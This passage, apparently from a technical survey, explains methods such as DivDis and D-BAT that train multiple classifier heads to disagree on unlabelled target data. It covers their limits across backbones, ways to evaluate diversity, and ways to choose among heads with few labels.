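| 0011 | 2 | 2 |
| 1001 | 2 | 2 |
| 0110 | 2 | 2 |

In the other pairs too, opposite strings never agree, and all the rest agree on exactly two points. With two opposite heads, such as 1010 and 0101, one is always right on at least half the points, and the other five heads don't improve that guarantee.

The strings come from the Hadamard code, which engineers use to correct errors in transmitted messages. One way to build it is to start with the strings 1 and 0 and write out each string twice, once followed by a copy of itself and once followed by its opposite. This gives 11, 10, 00 and 01. Repeating the step gives eight strings of length four, which are 1111 and the seven heads. After each step, any two strings still differ in at least half their places, so if one string is the truth, all the others are at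 most 50% accurate.

The same construction works for any correct labels. If they are 1100 instead of 1111, flipping the last two digits of every string puts the correct labels back in the set without changing where any two strings agree. Doubling only produces lengths of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and some other lengths allow fewer heads. Three points, for example, allow at most three. This hardly weakens the argument, since 1,024 target points allow 2,047 such heads. Benoit and colleagues also prove a version for more classes, under some restrictions on the numbers. With three classes and nine target points, there can be 26 heads that are each right on at most a third of the points.

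The DivDis and D-BAT penalties don't rule out these sets. Suppose the correct labels for four points are 1100. Two heads that answer 1010 and 1001 have the lowest possible DivDis penalty, because their mutual information is zero (each possible pair of answers occurs once) and each head uses both classes equally often. Two heads that answer 1010 and 0101 have the lowest possible D-BAT penalty, because they disagree on every point. All of these heads are right on only two points.

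### Which rules training favours

DivDis and D-BAT often found a good bird classifier with only two heads. This would almost never happen if training picked a valid labelling at random, so something besides the penalty must be limiting which labellings the heads learn. Benoit and colleagues argue that the architecture and the pretraining make some rules much easier to learn than others, and that the diverse heads are biased towards those same rules.

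The researchers tested the idea with the agreement score that Atanov and colleagues had used to search for learnable labellings. To score a head, they had it label the source images and the unlabelled images. They then trained two new networks on those labels from different random starts and measured how often the two gave the same answer on other images. Networks trained on a labelling with no pattern learn nothing they can apply to new images, so they agree less.

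The CIFAR-10 task was to separate five of the ten classes from the other five. A second, easily learned labelling served as the shortcut. None of the networks in the table was pretrained.

| Labelling | CIFAR-10, agreement score | CIFAR-10, accuracy | Waterbirds, agreement score | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.83 | 100% | 0.84 | 100% |
| Random labels on the unlabelled images | 0.63 | 50% | 0.55 | 50% |
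| D-BAT | 0.82 | 60.1% | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| DivDis | 0.81 | 57.3% | 0.91 | 28.9% |

The diverse heads have agreement scores far above those of random labels and about as high as those of the true labels, or higher. The heads evidently follow regular rules that networks learn easily, rather than arbitrary labellings produced by the disagreement penalty. But their accuracies are poor, so these rules are mostly not the intended ones. Two other architectures gave the same result on CIFAR-10, with agreement scores of 0.85 to 0.90 and accuracies of 56% to 59%.

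Pretraining the network on ImageNet raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 59.1% for D-BAT and 81.3% for DivDis, while both agreement scores fell slightly, to 0.86. The score therefore doesn't distinguish useful rules from useless ones. It also doesn't measure which rules a pretrained network tends to learn, because the two networks used to compute it were always trained from scratch.

### Ten backbones compared

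Benoit and colleagues then trained D-BAT and DivDis with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. Eight of the ten used the same ImageNet photographs for pretraining, some with labels and some with self-supervised methods, which learn without labels. ViT stands for vision transformer, an architecture that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. The table gives average accuracy on Office-Home and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC. The figures are for D-BAT's second network and the better of DivDis's two heads.

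| Backbone | Office-Home: ERM | D-BAT | DivDis | Waterbirds-CC: ERM | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ViT, no pretraining | 5.1% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 13.5% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised (SwAV) | 20.6% | 21.3% | 23.1% | 7.0% | 22.6% | 20.4% |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised (SimCLRv2) | 43.9% | 46.1% | 39.6% | 9.2% | 15.4% | 22.5% |
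| ResNet-50, self-supervised (MoCo-v2) | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| ViT, self-supervised (MAE) | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| ViT, self-supervised (DINO) | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% |
| ResNet-50, labels and adversarial training | 53.6% | 55.5% | 51.4% | 20.9% | 49.7% | 47.1% |
| ResNet-50, labels | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
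| ViT, labels | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |

For each method and dataset, the best backbone beats the second-best by 10 to 21 points. No backbone is best on every dataset. The ViT pretrained with labels is best on Office-Home, but with DivDis it reaches only 22.7% on Waterbirds-CC, where ResNet-50 reaches 70.5%.

On Office-Home, the backbone matters far more than the diversity penalty. Replacing the labelled ResNet-50 with the labelled ViT adds 17.6 points to ERM, while D-BAT adds at most about 6 points to ERM on the same backbone. On Waterbirds-CC, however, D-BAT adds 44 points with the MAE backbone and 38 with the labelled ResNet-50, so disagreement helps when the backbone already provides features that separate the bird from its surroundings.

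Some of the worst results may come from poor settings. DivDis used one learning rate and three candidate penalty weights for every backbone on these datasets. With DINO on Office-Home, it scored 10.3%, compared with 55.5% for ERM, which looks more like failed training than a bad choice of rule. Even so, a developer trying a new backbone would face the same problem.

ImageNet accuracy does not reliably indicate which backbone to choose. The MAE version of the ViT had the highest ImageNet accuracy after further training but was never the best choice here, and DINO ranked third on ImageNet. The developer may therefore have to compare several backbones on labelled data in which the rules conflict.

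### Changing the target data reverses the ranking

The best backbone also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues showed this using D-BAT with two architectures, an MLP (a fully connected network) and ResNet18 (a small convolutional network, which detects local patterns). The true labels again divided the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. For each architecture, they chose a different shortcut labelling that it learns more easily than the true one.

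The source consisted of about 12,000 images on which the true labels and both shortcuts agreed. The researchers kept these images the same and changed only the target.

| Target data | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| The truth always contradicts the MLP's shortcut and matches ResNet18's half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The truth always contradicts ResNet18's shortcut and matches the MLP's half the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

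D-BAT trains its first network in the standard way, so the first MLP learns the MLP's shortcut. The second MLP learns to predict the opposite label on every target image, which is always correct in the first dataset. The first ResNet18 learns the other shortcut, which is correct on half of those images, so a second network that always predicts the opposite label is also correct on only half. In the second dataset, the results for the two architectures are reversed. When the researchers blended the two targets in different proportions, accuracy changed steadily from one extreme to the other.

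A ViT and a ResNet18 also swapped ranks, though the change was smaller. The ViT scored 76.4% on its favourable target and 68.1% on its unfavourable one, while the ResNet18 scored 79.0% and 58.1%.

The researchers built these datasets to make one architecture fail, much as an attacker would, so the size of the reversal is weak evidence about ordinary data. They also tested only D-BAT. The mechanism is more general, because D-BAT depends on the mix rate between the intended rule and whichever rule the first network learned. If a new backbone relies on something other than the background, such as the colour of the image, a developer who measures how often bird and background conflict is measuring the wrong rate.

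### How many heads are worth training

If two heads miss the intended rule, more heads might find it. Benoit and colleagues trained extra heads on the second-best backbone for each method and dataset to see if this could close the gap to the best backbone. The table gives the accuracy of the best head so far.

| Method and dataset | 2 heads | 3 heads | 4 heads | 5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT, Waterbirds-CC | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
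| DivDis, Waterbirds-CC | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| D-BAT, Office-Home | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| DivDis, Office-Home | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% |

None of these changes is meaningful. D-BAT's scores can't fall as networks are added, because each new network leaves the earlier ones unchanged. On Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's third, fourth and fifth networks each scored only about 45%. DivDis got worse on Waterbirds-CC as the number of heads grew to 64, even though its score was always that of the best head.

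Lee and colleagues had reported more encouraging results. On the quadrant problem, their 20 heads covered the full range of straight lines that fit the source data, so the researchers suggested that enough heads can cover the near-optimal set. On the four-tile collages, four heads did better than two on every tile, and the researchers called it crucial to use the correct number of heads.

The number of distinct rules in each dataset helps explain these findings. Suppose that one DivDis head follows the bird and another follows the background, the mix rate is 0.5 and the classes are equally common. A third head that is right wherever bird and background agree matches both rules on half the photographs. On each of the others, the two rules give opposite labels, so the third head has to match one or the other.

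| Third head | Mutual information with bird head | Mutual information with background head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the bird head | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Copies the background head | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Follows each on half of the conflicts | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

The penalty therefore pushes the third head towards a mixture, which is only 75% accurate on birds. D-BAT leaves even less room. If its first two networks confidently contradict each other, whatever the third one answers will match one of them. When the third network gives class 1 a probability of p, its average penalty is

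½ [ −ln p − ln(1 − p) ]

This is lowest at p = 0.5, so the third network does best on the target by giving both classes equal probability. The collages are different because all four tiles vary independently in the target images, so four heads can each use a different tile without any DivDis penalty. With only two heads, at least two tiles have no head of their own.

The quadrant problem has infinitely many valid rules, but they differ only in the angle of the line. If 20 heads were evenly spaced over the valid quarter turn, every valid line would be within 2.4 degrees of one of them and would disagree with it on at most about 2% of the target square. This coverage depends on restricting the heads to straight lines. For a flexible network, each additional target point doubles the number of possible labellings, so 20 heads are far too few to cover them.

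The decline at 64 heads probably has a more mundane cause. Benoit and colleagues suspect that training fails to reduce the diversity penalty properly beyond about eight heads because the penalty is averaged over all pairs. With 64 heads, each head belongs to only 63 of the 2,016 pairs, or one in 32. Their written objective still includes each head's full source loss, so the pressure to differ, relative to the pressure to fit the labels, is 32 times weaker than with two heads. They suggest penalising the most similar pair instead of the average, but describe their investigation as preliminary. A larger penalty weight might also help.

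### Larger backbones and more recent tests

Stronger pretraining does not automatically make heads more diverse. Rubinstein and colleagues trained sets of five models on ImageNet using a frozen vision transformer pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k. They counted the different predictions for each image, from 1 (all the same) to 5 (all different). On slightly corrupted photographs, the average was 1.04 for both D-BAT and DivDis, compared with 1.09 for models that differed only in their random seed. D-BAT did produce more disagreement on photographs of unfamiliar objects, averaging 1.91 against 1.23.

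Freezing the backbone may be one limit on the explanations that heads find. When the researchers trained only the last layer of each model instead of the last two, the models became worse at recognising unfamiliar images, with the AUC falling from 0.941 to 0.928 on one collection and from 0.977 to 0.964 on another. They argue that the loss for a single linear layer has no separate valleys under ordinary training, so the heads end up with similar weights. ImageNet's 1,000 classes may also leave little room for different valid rules. Lee and colleagues state that DivDis won't produce diverse heads when only one rule can fit the labels.

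Averaging over more models can still help. SED's averaged predictions on ImageNet-R were more accurate with 50 models than with five, although its best single model was only about as good as the best one from ordinary ensembles. To and colleagues found that the gains from averaging also level off. Five prototypes per class gave a relative gain of 2.4%, 15 gave 3.7%, and 25 or 40 brought no further improvement. Because the prototypes need extra labelled data, these gains don't indicate how many DivDis heads a developer needs.

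*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tested much larger pretrained models, but its evidence is indirect because none of them had diverse heads. In one comparison, CLIP and SAM3 did worse than ERM when used without any training on the task. Several large models did well at identifying dog breeds against changing backgrounds, which the paper attributes partly to the many dogs in their pretraining data. These results suggest that a larger backbone brings biases from its pretraining data that may or may not suit the task. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of ten backbones with models of this size.

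## Measuring whether the heads are valid and different

The penalty, the target data and the backbone all affect which rules the heads learn, so a developer has to check the heads after each training run. The natural order is to check whether every head fits the source labels, then how often the heads disagree on target data, whether they recover known concepts, and which features they use. Source accuracy comes first because a head that guesses at random disagrees with every other head about half the time and would look very diverse.

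### Source accuracy of every head

A developer should measure each head's accuracy on held-out source data separately and look at the lowest score. If one head scores 100% and another 80%, the 90% average hides that the second head doesn't explain the labels. ERM's accuracy on the same data is a useful reference, because noisy labels can keep even the best rule well below 100%.

Feng and colleagues turned this check into a threshold. They accepted any model whose combined error on labels and concepts was at most 0.03 higher than that of the ordinarily trained model with the lowest validation error. That allows a loss of roughly 1.5 percentage points in each kind of accuracy. One method they compared trains several output layers on a shared backbone to make different predictions. On three of the five datasets, none of its models met the threshold. Without the threshold, some disagreement caused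 by those models' errors would have counted as diversity.

### Disagreement on target data

Pairwise disagreement is the share of the n target examples on which two heads give different answers:

D(fᵢ, fⱼ) = (number of x with fᵢ(x) ≠ fⱼ(x)) / n

With more than two heads, researchers usually average the disagreement rate over all pairs, which can hide identical heads. Suppose three of four heads are identical and the fourth disagrees with them on half the examples. Three of the six pairs then disagree half the time and the other three never do, so the average is 25%. The average is also 25% if every pair disagrees on a quarter of the examples. The rates for individual pairs distinguish the two cases.

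Mutual information, or how much one head's answer reveals about the other's, can also measure diversity. For evaluation, calculating it from the heads' final answers is safer than using their probabilities. Lee and colleagues use probabilities in the DivDis training loss because gradient descent needs a smooth quantity. But if two heads use both classes equally often and always give the same answer with only 60% confidence, their mutual information calculated from probabilities is about 0.001 nats, close to the zero expected of independent heads. Calculated from final answers, it is 0.69 nats, the maximum.

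A related measure compares each head's probabilities with the average over all heads. Anumasa and colleagues train their heads with a measure of this kind, which is zero when all heads predict the same probabilities. It works for any number of heads, but it also rises when two heads give the same answer with different confidence.

A higher or lower score on these measures is not necessarily better. If the bird and background rules conflict on 10% of the target photographs, two heads that disagree on 50% can't both be right about their concepts. DivDis directly lowers mutual information and D-BAT directly raises disagreement, so a good score for either method on its own measure shows mainly that the training worked as designed. Heads can also disagree by the right amount when one is inverted or the split between them is arbitrary, so the next check uses known concepts.

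### Matching heads to concepts

On a test set with labels for both the bird and the background, researchers can score every head on both concepts. Suppose that two heads have these accuracies:

| | Birds | Backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 90% | 55% |
| Head B | 60% | 80% |

Nothing in training determines which head is the bird head, so the evaluation tries both assignments. Giving birds to A and backgrounds to B yields an average of (90 + 80)/2 = 85%. The reverse yields (55 + 60)/2 = 57.5%. The accuracy after matching is the higher of the two, 85%. For K heads and K concepts, the definition is

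max over π of (1/K) Σᵢ accuracy(fᵢ, C_π(i))

where π runs over all the ways to give each head a different concept. This corresponds to the error that Daniels and colleagues set out to minimise in their definition of diverse generalisation.

The one-to-one rule keeps a single head from being counted more than once. In the collage tests, Lee and colleagues reported the highest accuracy any head reached on each tile, so the same head could count for several tiles. Similarly, a head that mixes the bird and the background could score 75% on both, making it look as if the method had partly found two rules.

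The matched average of 85% is less impressive than it sounds, because two identical heads can also score high. If bird and background conflict on a share r of the photographs, two heads that both follow the background perfectly score 100% on backgrounds and 1 − r on birds, for a matched average of 1 − r/2. That is 75% at r = 0.5, which is below 85%, but 95% at r = 0.1, which is above it. Daniels and colleagues avoid this problem in their main results by reporting the gain over ERM.

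The two accuracies also show what a single head does when the concepts conflict. Let a be the head's accuracy where bird and background agree, and c the share of conflicts on which it follows the bird. Then

bird accuracy = (1 − r)a + rc

background accuracy = (1 − r)a + r(1 − c)

At r = 0.5, head A's scores give a = 95% and c = 85%, so its predictions match the bird on most conflicts. Head B's scores give a = 90% and c = 30%. Most of its 60% on birds comes from photographs on which the background gives the same answer, so that score doesn't show that the head has partly learned to recognize birds.

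### What the best head hides

Many papers report only the best head's accuracy on the intended concept, which doesn't measure whether the method has found a second rule. In the example, the best head is head A, with 90% accuracy on birds. If head B were an exact copy of head A, this figure would still be 90%, but the matched average would fall from 85% to 72.5%.

On the original Waterbirds, DivDis was almost as good as ACE on birds but much worse on backgrounds. The two accuracies that Daniels and colleagues report average about 92% for ACE (with a lower bound of 0.5), 82% for DivDis and 74% for ERM. Bird and background conflict in about half the test photographs, so ERM's score is close to the 75% expected from two copies of one rule. Finding the second rule matters most when the developer doesn't yet know which rule is intended.

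The best-head score also depends on information that training did not use, because finding the best head requires comparing the heads' answers with correct target labels. Such a perfect chooser is usually called an oracle, and Benoit and colleagues say they assume one. They wanted to study the training stage by itself, since no later choice can help if none of the heads has learned the intended rule. This is a sensible way to measure what the heads contain, but it overstates what a developer without target labels would get.

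Part of the overstatement is due to chance. Suppose 64 heads all have a true accuracy of 65%, and a researcher tests them on 500 images. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 2.1 points. If the heads' errors are independent, the best of the 64 will score about 70% on average. Real heads share many errors, so the effect is usually smaller. A researcher can remove this effect by choosing the head on one part of the labelled test data and scoring it on another.

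### Which features the heads use

A head can score high on a concept without using it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that linear classifiers for detecting a concept in a network's internal features are often accurate while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. A head that matches the waterbird labels might be using feather colour or the size of the bird, so further tests have to examine the inputs.

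The simplest test is to compute the correlation between each input coordinate and the head's prediction, as Lee and colleagues did for their three-coordinate toy problem. This works only on data in which the features vary independently. The table uses the quadrant problem to show why, giving the correlations first for points spread evenly over all four quadrants and then for the labelled quadrants alone.

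| Rule | All quadrants: a | All quadrants: b | Labelled quadrants: a | Labelled quadrants: b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| Horizontal | 0 | −0.87 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| Diagonal | 0.58 | −0.58 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

All three rules make the same predictions in the labelled quadrants, so their correlations there are identical. Even on good data, the test can miss a feature that matters. If a coordinate's classes alternate in five bands symmetric around zero, a head can depend completely on that coordinate even though the correlation between the coordinate and the prediction is zero. The test is of little use for photographs, since no single pixel represents "bird".

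Decorrelated test sets, such as the collages and the coloured digits of Pagliardini and colleagues, give stronger evidence because only one feature in them still predicts the label. A head that ignores that feature performs at chance.

Another design changes only one cue. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tests sound classifiers on recordings with and without a sound event that accompanied one class during training. Only that class's recordings differ between the two tests, so any change in the results must come from them. The study also runs both tests on classifiers trained without the misleading event, which helps show whether removing the sound makes recordings harder to classify for some unrelated reason. For diverse heads, a similar test would paste the same bird onto land and water backgrounds and count how often each head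 changes its answer.

Feng and colleagues use two measures that compare models without a special test set. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) tabulates how similar a model's internal representations are for every pair of inputs, then compares two models' tables. A score of 1 means the patterns match. CKA can't distinguish ordinary heads on one backbone, because they all receive the same features and would always score 1. Feng and colleagues could use it because each of their models produces its own concept scores. The other measure uses SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it. They calculate how important each concept is to each model and compare the results. On animals, birds and everyday objects, their models differed more than the baselines on both measures. These results are better evidence of difference than low similarity between concept scores, because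 the training penalty lowers that similarity directly.

### Grad-CAM heat maps

When no decorrelated data exist, researchers often turn to heat maps, and Grad-CAM is one of the most popular methods for making them. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a set of activation maps B₁, B₂ and so on, each of which records where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes how much a small increase at each position of a map would raise the score of the predicted class, and averages this over the whole map to get one weight αᵥ. The heat map is

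max(0, Σᵥ αᵥBᵥ)

enlarged to the size of the image. Two heads on one backbone share the activation maps, so their heat maps can differ only because their weights do.

On MNIST-CIFAR, Lee and colleagues found that one head's heat map covered the digit and the other's covered the vehicle, although both heads gave the same label. Six more random source images showed the same difference. Comparing heat maps required no target labels and revealed a difference that the heads' answers on source data could not.

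However, a heat map can't prove that the network used the area it highlights. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, demonstrated this by permanently setting a network's weights from the lower part of the activation maps to zero, so that the bottom 54 of an image's 224 rows of pixels could not affect the output. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet validation photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% for an unmasked version. They then gave the masked network images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the invisible part.

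Grad-CAM highlighted the invisible animal too. On two sets of 100 images, the heat map's strength in the invisible strip (the square root of the summed squares) averaged 22.7% and 21.6% of the whole map's strength. Grad-CAM has only one weight for each activation map, so if the network uses a pattern at the top of the image, the same pattern at the bottom lights up too. A variant called HiResCAM uses a separate weight for each position and never highlighted the strip, but it left 61% of the image blank when only 24% was invisible to the network.

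This particular error should not occur when a network averages each activation map and passes the averages to a linear head, because every position then has the same weight. Heat maps still show only location, so they couldn't separate colour from shape in a coloured digit, or the beak from the feathers if both are in the highlighted area. They also don't show whether the answer would change if the highlighted object changed. In the MNIST-CIFAR case, the stronger evidence is that DivDis reached over 75% accuracy on vehicles when digits and vehicles were paired at random, which a head that used only the digit could not do.

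### Tuning without target labels

The same measurements affect training, because a developer has to choose the penalty weights and decide when to stop. With labelled target data, the developer could pick the settings with the best target accuracy. Two of the main papers disagree about what to use without those labels.

Lee and colleagues recommend using source accuracy to choose DivDis's two penalty weights. They trained DivDis on the original Waterbirds with four values for each weight and recorded average source accuracy, average target accuracy and worst-group target accuracy. The three measures rose and fell together, so the settings with the best source accuracy also had close to the best worst-group accuracy. The pattern was similar on the original CelebA.

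Daniels and colleagues tested the idea on five datasets with complete correlations by comparing the loss on held-out data with the error on the target concepts. The result was different for each method.

| Method | Source loss alone | Source loss plus target penalty |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | No correlation with target error | Depends on the mix rate |
| ACE | Negative correlation | Almost perfect positive correlation |
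| D-BAT | Strong positive correlation | Depends on the mix rate |

A positive correlation means that a lower loss goes with a lower target error. The correlation for ACE is negative, so choosing the version with the lowest source loss would tend to pick one with a higher target error.

Most of the conflict comes from differences in the source data. On the original Waterbirds, the counterexamples limit the background rule to about 95% source accuracy, while the bird rule can reach 100%, so source accuracy gives some information about which rule a head has learned. In a completely correlated dataset, both rules can reach 100%, which is why Daniels and colleagues expected source accuracy to fail there. The papers also measured success differently. Lee and colleagues looked at worst-group performance on the intended concept, while Daniels and colleagues looked at errors on both concepts.

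The differences between methods are harder to explain. For ACE, the negative correlation may arise because two heads that both use the easy feature fit the source best, while a head that learns a harder feature fits it slightly worse. D-BAT, by contrast, pushes its second network to disagree with the first too often at most mix rates, so a high source loss may mean that the second network has begun to contradict the rule it should learn. These explanations fit the results, but the experiments do not test them directly.

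Daniels and colleagues therefore add the target penalty to the source loss when they choose settings. They give the penalty a weight of 1, whatever its weight in training, because a very small training weight would otherwise look good simply by shrinking the penalty. The combined loss works best for ACE, whose penalty can be near zero for the true concepts over a range of mix rates. For DivDis and D-BAT, it works well only when the mix rate suits the method. On the original Waterbirds, it gave extremely poor results for D-BAT, so they chose that method's version by source accuracy instead.

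Source accuracy is a reasonable guide for tuning DivDis when the source data contains examples where the unintended feature and the label disagree. If the two always agree, source accuracy can only rule out invalid heads. A developer who hasn't identified the unintended feature won't know which case applies, so the safest option is to tune on a small set of labelled target examples.

### A fair comparison with ERM

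The ERM models need the same backbone and pretraining as the diverse heads, because some backbones may not learn the shortcut. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped a planned Waterbirds test of reliance on backgrounds because the pretrained models DinoV2, ViT and SigLIP did not seem to pick up the correlation between bird type and background. If a diverse head on such a backbone relies on the bird, that would not be evidence that the penalty helped.

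ERM should also have as many attempts as there are heads, and the same labels for tuning and for choosing a model. Feng and colleagues warn that a set of equally accurate models makes it easy to pick a flattering one afterwards. They suggest fixing the selection rule in advance, applying it to held-out data and reporting the whole set next to the chosen model. A fair comparison then needs at least these figures, with their variation over several random seeds:

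| Figure | Diverse heads | ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out source accuracy | Every head | Every model, on the same data |
| Disagreement on target data | Every pair, with the true mix rate if known | Pairs trained with different seeds |
| Accuracy on known concepts | Every head on every concept, and the matched average | The same |
| Worst-group accuracy | The chosen head, and separately the oracle's best head | The model chosen with the same labels, and the oracle's best |
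| Accuracy on decorrelated data | Every head on every feature | The same |
| Target data used | Number of unlabelled examples, and of labels for tuning and selection | The same |

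## Choosing one head or using them together

After training, a developer may have several heads that fit the source labels equally well but make conflicting predictions on target data. Choosing between them, called disambiguation, requires information that the source labels do not contain, such as labels for a few target examples or a person's judgement of what each head relies on. The developer can also keep all the heads and combine their predictions.

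### Labels for a random sample

The simplest approach is to label a random sample of target examples and keep the head that makes the fewest mistakes. Lee and colleagues derived how many labels are enough. Let N be the number of heads, Δ the gap between the error rates of the best and second-best heads, and δ the chance of picking the wrong head that the developer will accept. With natural logarithms, the number of labels is

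m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that the average of a random sample is far from the true average. With m labels, the chance that a head's measured error is off by more than Δ/2 is at most 2 exp(−mΔ²/2). For N heads, the chance that at least one is off by that much is at most N times this bound. If no head is off by that much, the best head still has the lowest measured error. Setting 2N exp(−mΔ²/2) equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

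Suppose two heads have error rates of 10% and 40%, so Δ is 0.3, and the developer wants 95% confidence, so δ is 0.05. Twice the sum of log 4 (1.39) and −log 0.05 (3.00) is 8.76. Dividing by Δ², which is 0.09, gives 97.4, so 98 labels are enough. The table shows other cases at the same confidence.

| Gap between the two best heads | Labels for 2 heads | Labels for 20 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 | 54 |
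| 0.3 | 98 | 149 |
| 0.1 | 877 | 1,337 |

Adding more heads requires few extra labels because the number needed grows only logarithmically with N, the number of heads. A small accuracy gap between heads requires many more labels to detect, but choosing the wrong head then loses less accuracy.

The formula gives the number of labels needed in the worst case, and far fewer are often enough. If the bird head is always right and the background head is wrong on 30% of the target photographs, one labeled photograph on which they disagree is enough to identify the bird head. The chance that a random sample of m photographs contains no such photograph is 0.7ᵐ, which falls below 5% at nine labels.

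### Labels where the heads disagree

A label for an example on which the heads agree does not help to choose between them, because they are either both right or both wrong. DivDis therefore normally uses active querying. It scores every target example by how far apart the heads' predictions are,

Σ_{i≠j} |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|

and a person labels only the examples with the highest scores.

Suppose the two heads with error rates of 10% and 40% disagree on 40% of the target examples. Then on 35% of all target examples, the better head must be right and the other wrong, and on 5% the reverse. The better head is therefore right on 87.5% of the disagreements. If the developer labels just three randomly chosen disagreements and keeps the head that is right on at least two, they will choose the better head 95.7% of the time.

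Comparing three labels with 98 overstates the benefit of targeting, because the formula is so cautious. A random sample would contain three conflicts after about eight labels on average. Targeting reduces labeling more when conflicts are rare: if the heads disagree on only 1% of the target, finding one conflict at random takes about 100 labels.

The calculation assumes that the developer picks conflicts at random, whereas DivDis picks the most extreme ones. These may all be of one kind, or be odd photographs that are hard to label. The formula doesn't cover them either, because its proof requires a random sample. Another advantage of a random sample is that somebody can label it before training, without knowing where the heads will disagree.

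On pictures that pair a digit with a vehicle, Lee and colleagues found the better of two heads with just one label when they used active querying. Random querying did about as well with 32 labels.

They also tested label efficiency on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, using between 4 and 128 labelled target examples. One comparison method was ERM trained on the source data plus the labelled examples, all of which break the correlation. The other, Deep Feature Reweighting, trains a network with ERM and then refits its last layer on a small labelled set with an equal number of examples from each group. DivDis with four labels had a higher worst-group accuracy than either method with 128. Even with random querying, DivDis needed far fewer labels than the other two methods.

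DivDis needs few labels mainly because it uses them to choose between two finished heads. That choice takes one yes-or-no answer, while refitting a layer means estimating all its weights. DivDis had already trained both heads using unlabelled target photographs, so the result shows that a developer with plenty of unlabelled target data can manage with very few labels.

### Inspection by a person

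A person can sometimes choose a head without labelling any target examples. For example, someone who knows that the labels describe vehicles can look at each head's Grad-CAM heat map for a single picture of a digit and a vehicle, then choose the head that relies on the vehicle. Lee and colleagues suggest automating this by comparing the heat maps with outlines of the labelled objects, where a dataset already includes them. The choice can be wrong if the heat maps don't accurately show what each head relies on.

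A person can also look at the examples on which the heads disagree most. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated an old and possibly invented story about a tank detector that had learned to recognise the weather. They trained a classifier on photographs of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and it failed on new photographs in which brightness and tanks were less closely linked. Their software then used the new, unlabelled photographs to produce a second classifier. They needed only two photographs to tell the classifiers apart, because the original took one for a tank and the other for a forest, and the new classifier did the reverse. It was clear from these two photographs that the original relied on brightness.

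This demonstration, by the company Aligned AI, included no technical details or accuracy figures. It also used an easy case, because anyone can see both a tank and the brightness of a photograph. Two photographs usually differ in many ways, so a person may misidentify why the heads disagree. If the heads differ in how they use the texture of lung tissue, even a radiologist may be unable to name the difference, but could still label the films.

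### When no head is right

No method of choosing can improve the heads themselves. On Waterbirds-CC, for example, picking the better of two independently trained models barely helped, because both relied on the background.

Labelling only the conflicts can hide this kind of failure. With two classes, exactly one of the two heads is right on each conflict, so the better head always scores at least 50% on them. If both heads follow the background and disagree only on a few badly lit photographs, one may be right on nearly all of those and still misclassify almost every waterbird on land. Labelling a separate random sample would reveal the problem. With 100 labels, a measured accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about four points, which is precise enough to tell a mediocre head from a good one.

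A score near 50 to 50 on the conflicts suggests that neither head has learned the intended rule, because a head that had would be right on every conflict. In the arbitrary split described earlier, each head follows the bird on half the conflicts and the background on the other half. Both heads have the same error rate, so Δ is zero and no number of labels can identify a better one. A developer who sees an even score should change the backbone or the target data, or use the labels for ordinary training.

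### Averaging as a warning

A developer who keeps all the heads can average their probabilities. Two heads may each be confident but disagree, with one giving "waterbird" a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.05. The average is then 0.5, which indicates that the source labels do not determine the answer.

Pagliardini and colleagues designed D-BAT partly for this purpose. They trained groups of four networks on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, using images from the other five as the unlabelled data on which the networks should disagree. They tested the groups on images from CIFAR-100, a collection of 100 other kinds of object, and recorded the probability each group gave its top class. This probability should be low, since none of the five classes is correct.

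| Method | Accuracy on the five classes | Confidence on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Four networks with different seeds | 92.0% | Often above 0.9 |
| MC-Dropout | 90.4% | Often above 0.9 |
| D-BAT | 91.2% | Mostly below 0.7 |

MC-Dropout estimates uncertainty by running a network many times with random units switched off. D-BAT greatly reduced false confidence compared with ordinary retraining, but lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

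The comparison favours D-BAT somewhat, because it was trained to disagree on unlabelled images of unfamiliar objects and the other methods were not. The CIFAR-100 images were not part of that training, though, so its low confidence on unfamiliar objects did carry over to a different dataset. The published histograms cover only unfamiliar images. For low confidence to be a useful warning, confidence must also be high on familiar images, or people would have to check everything.

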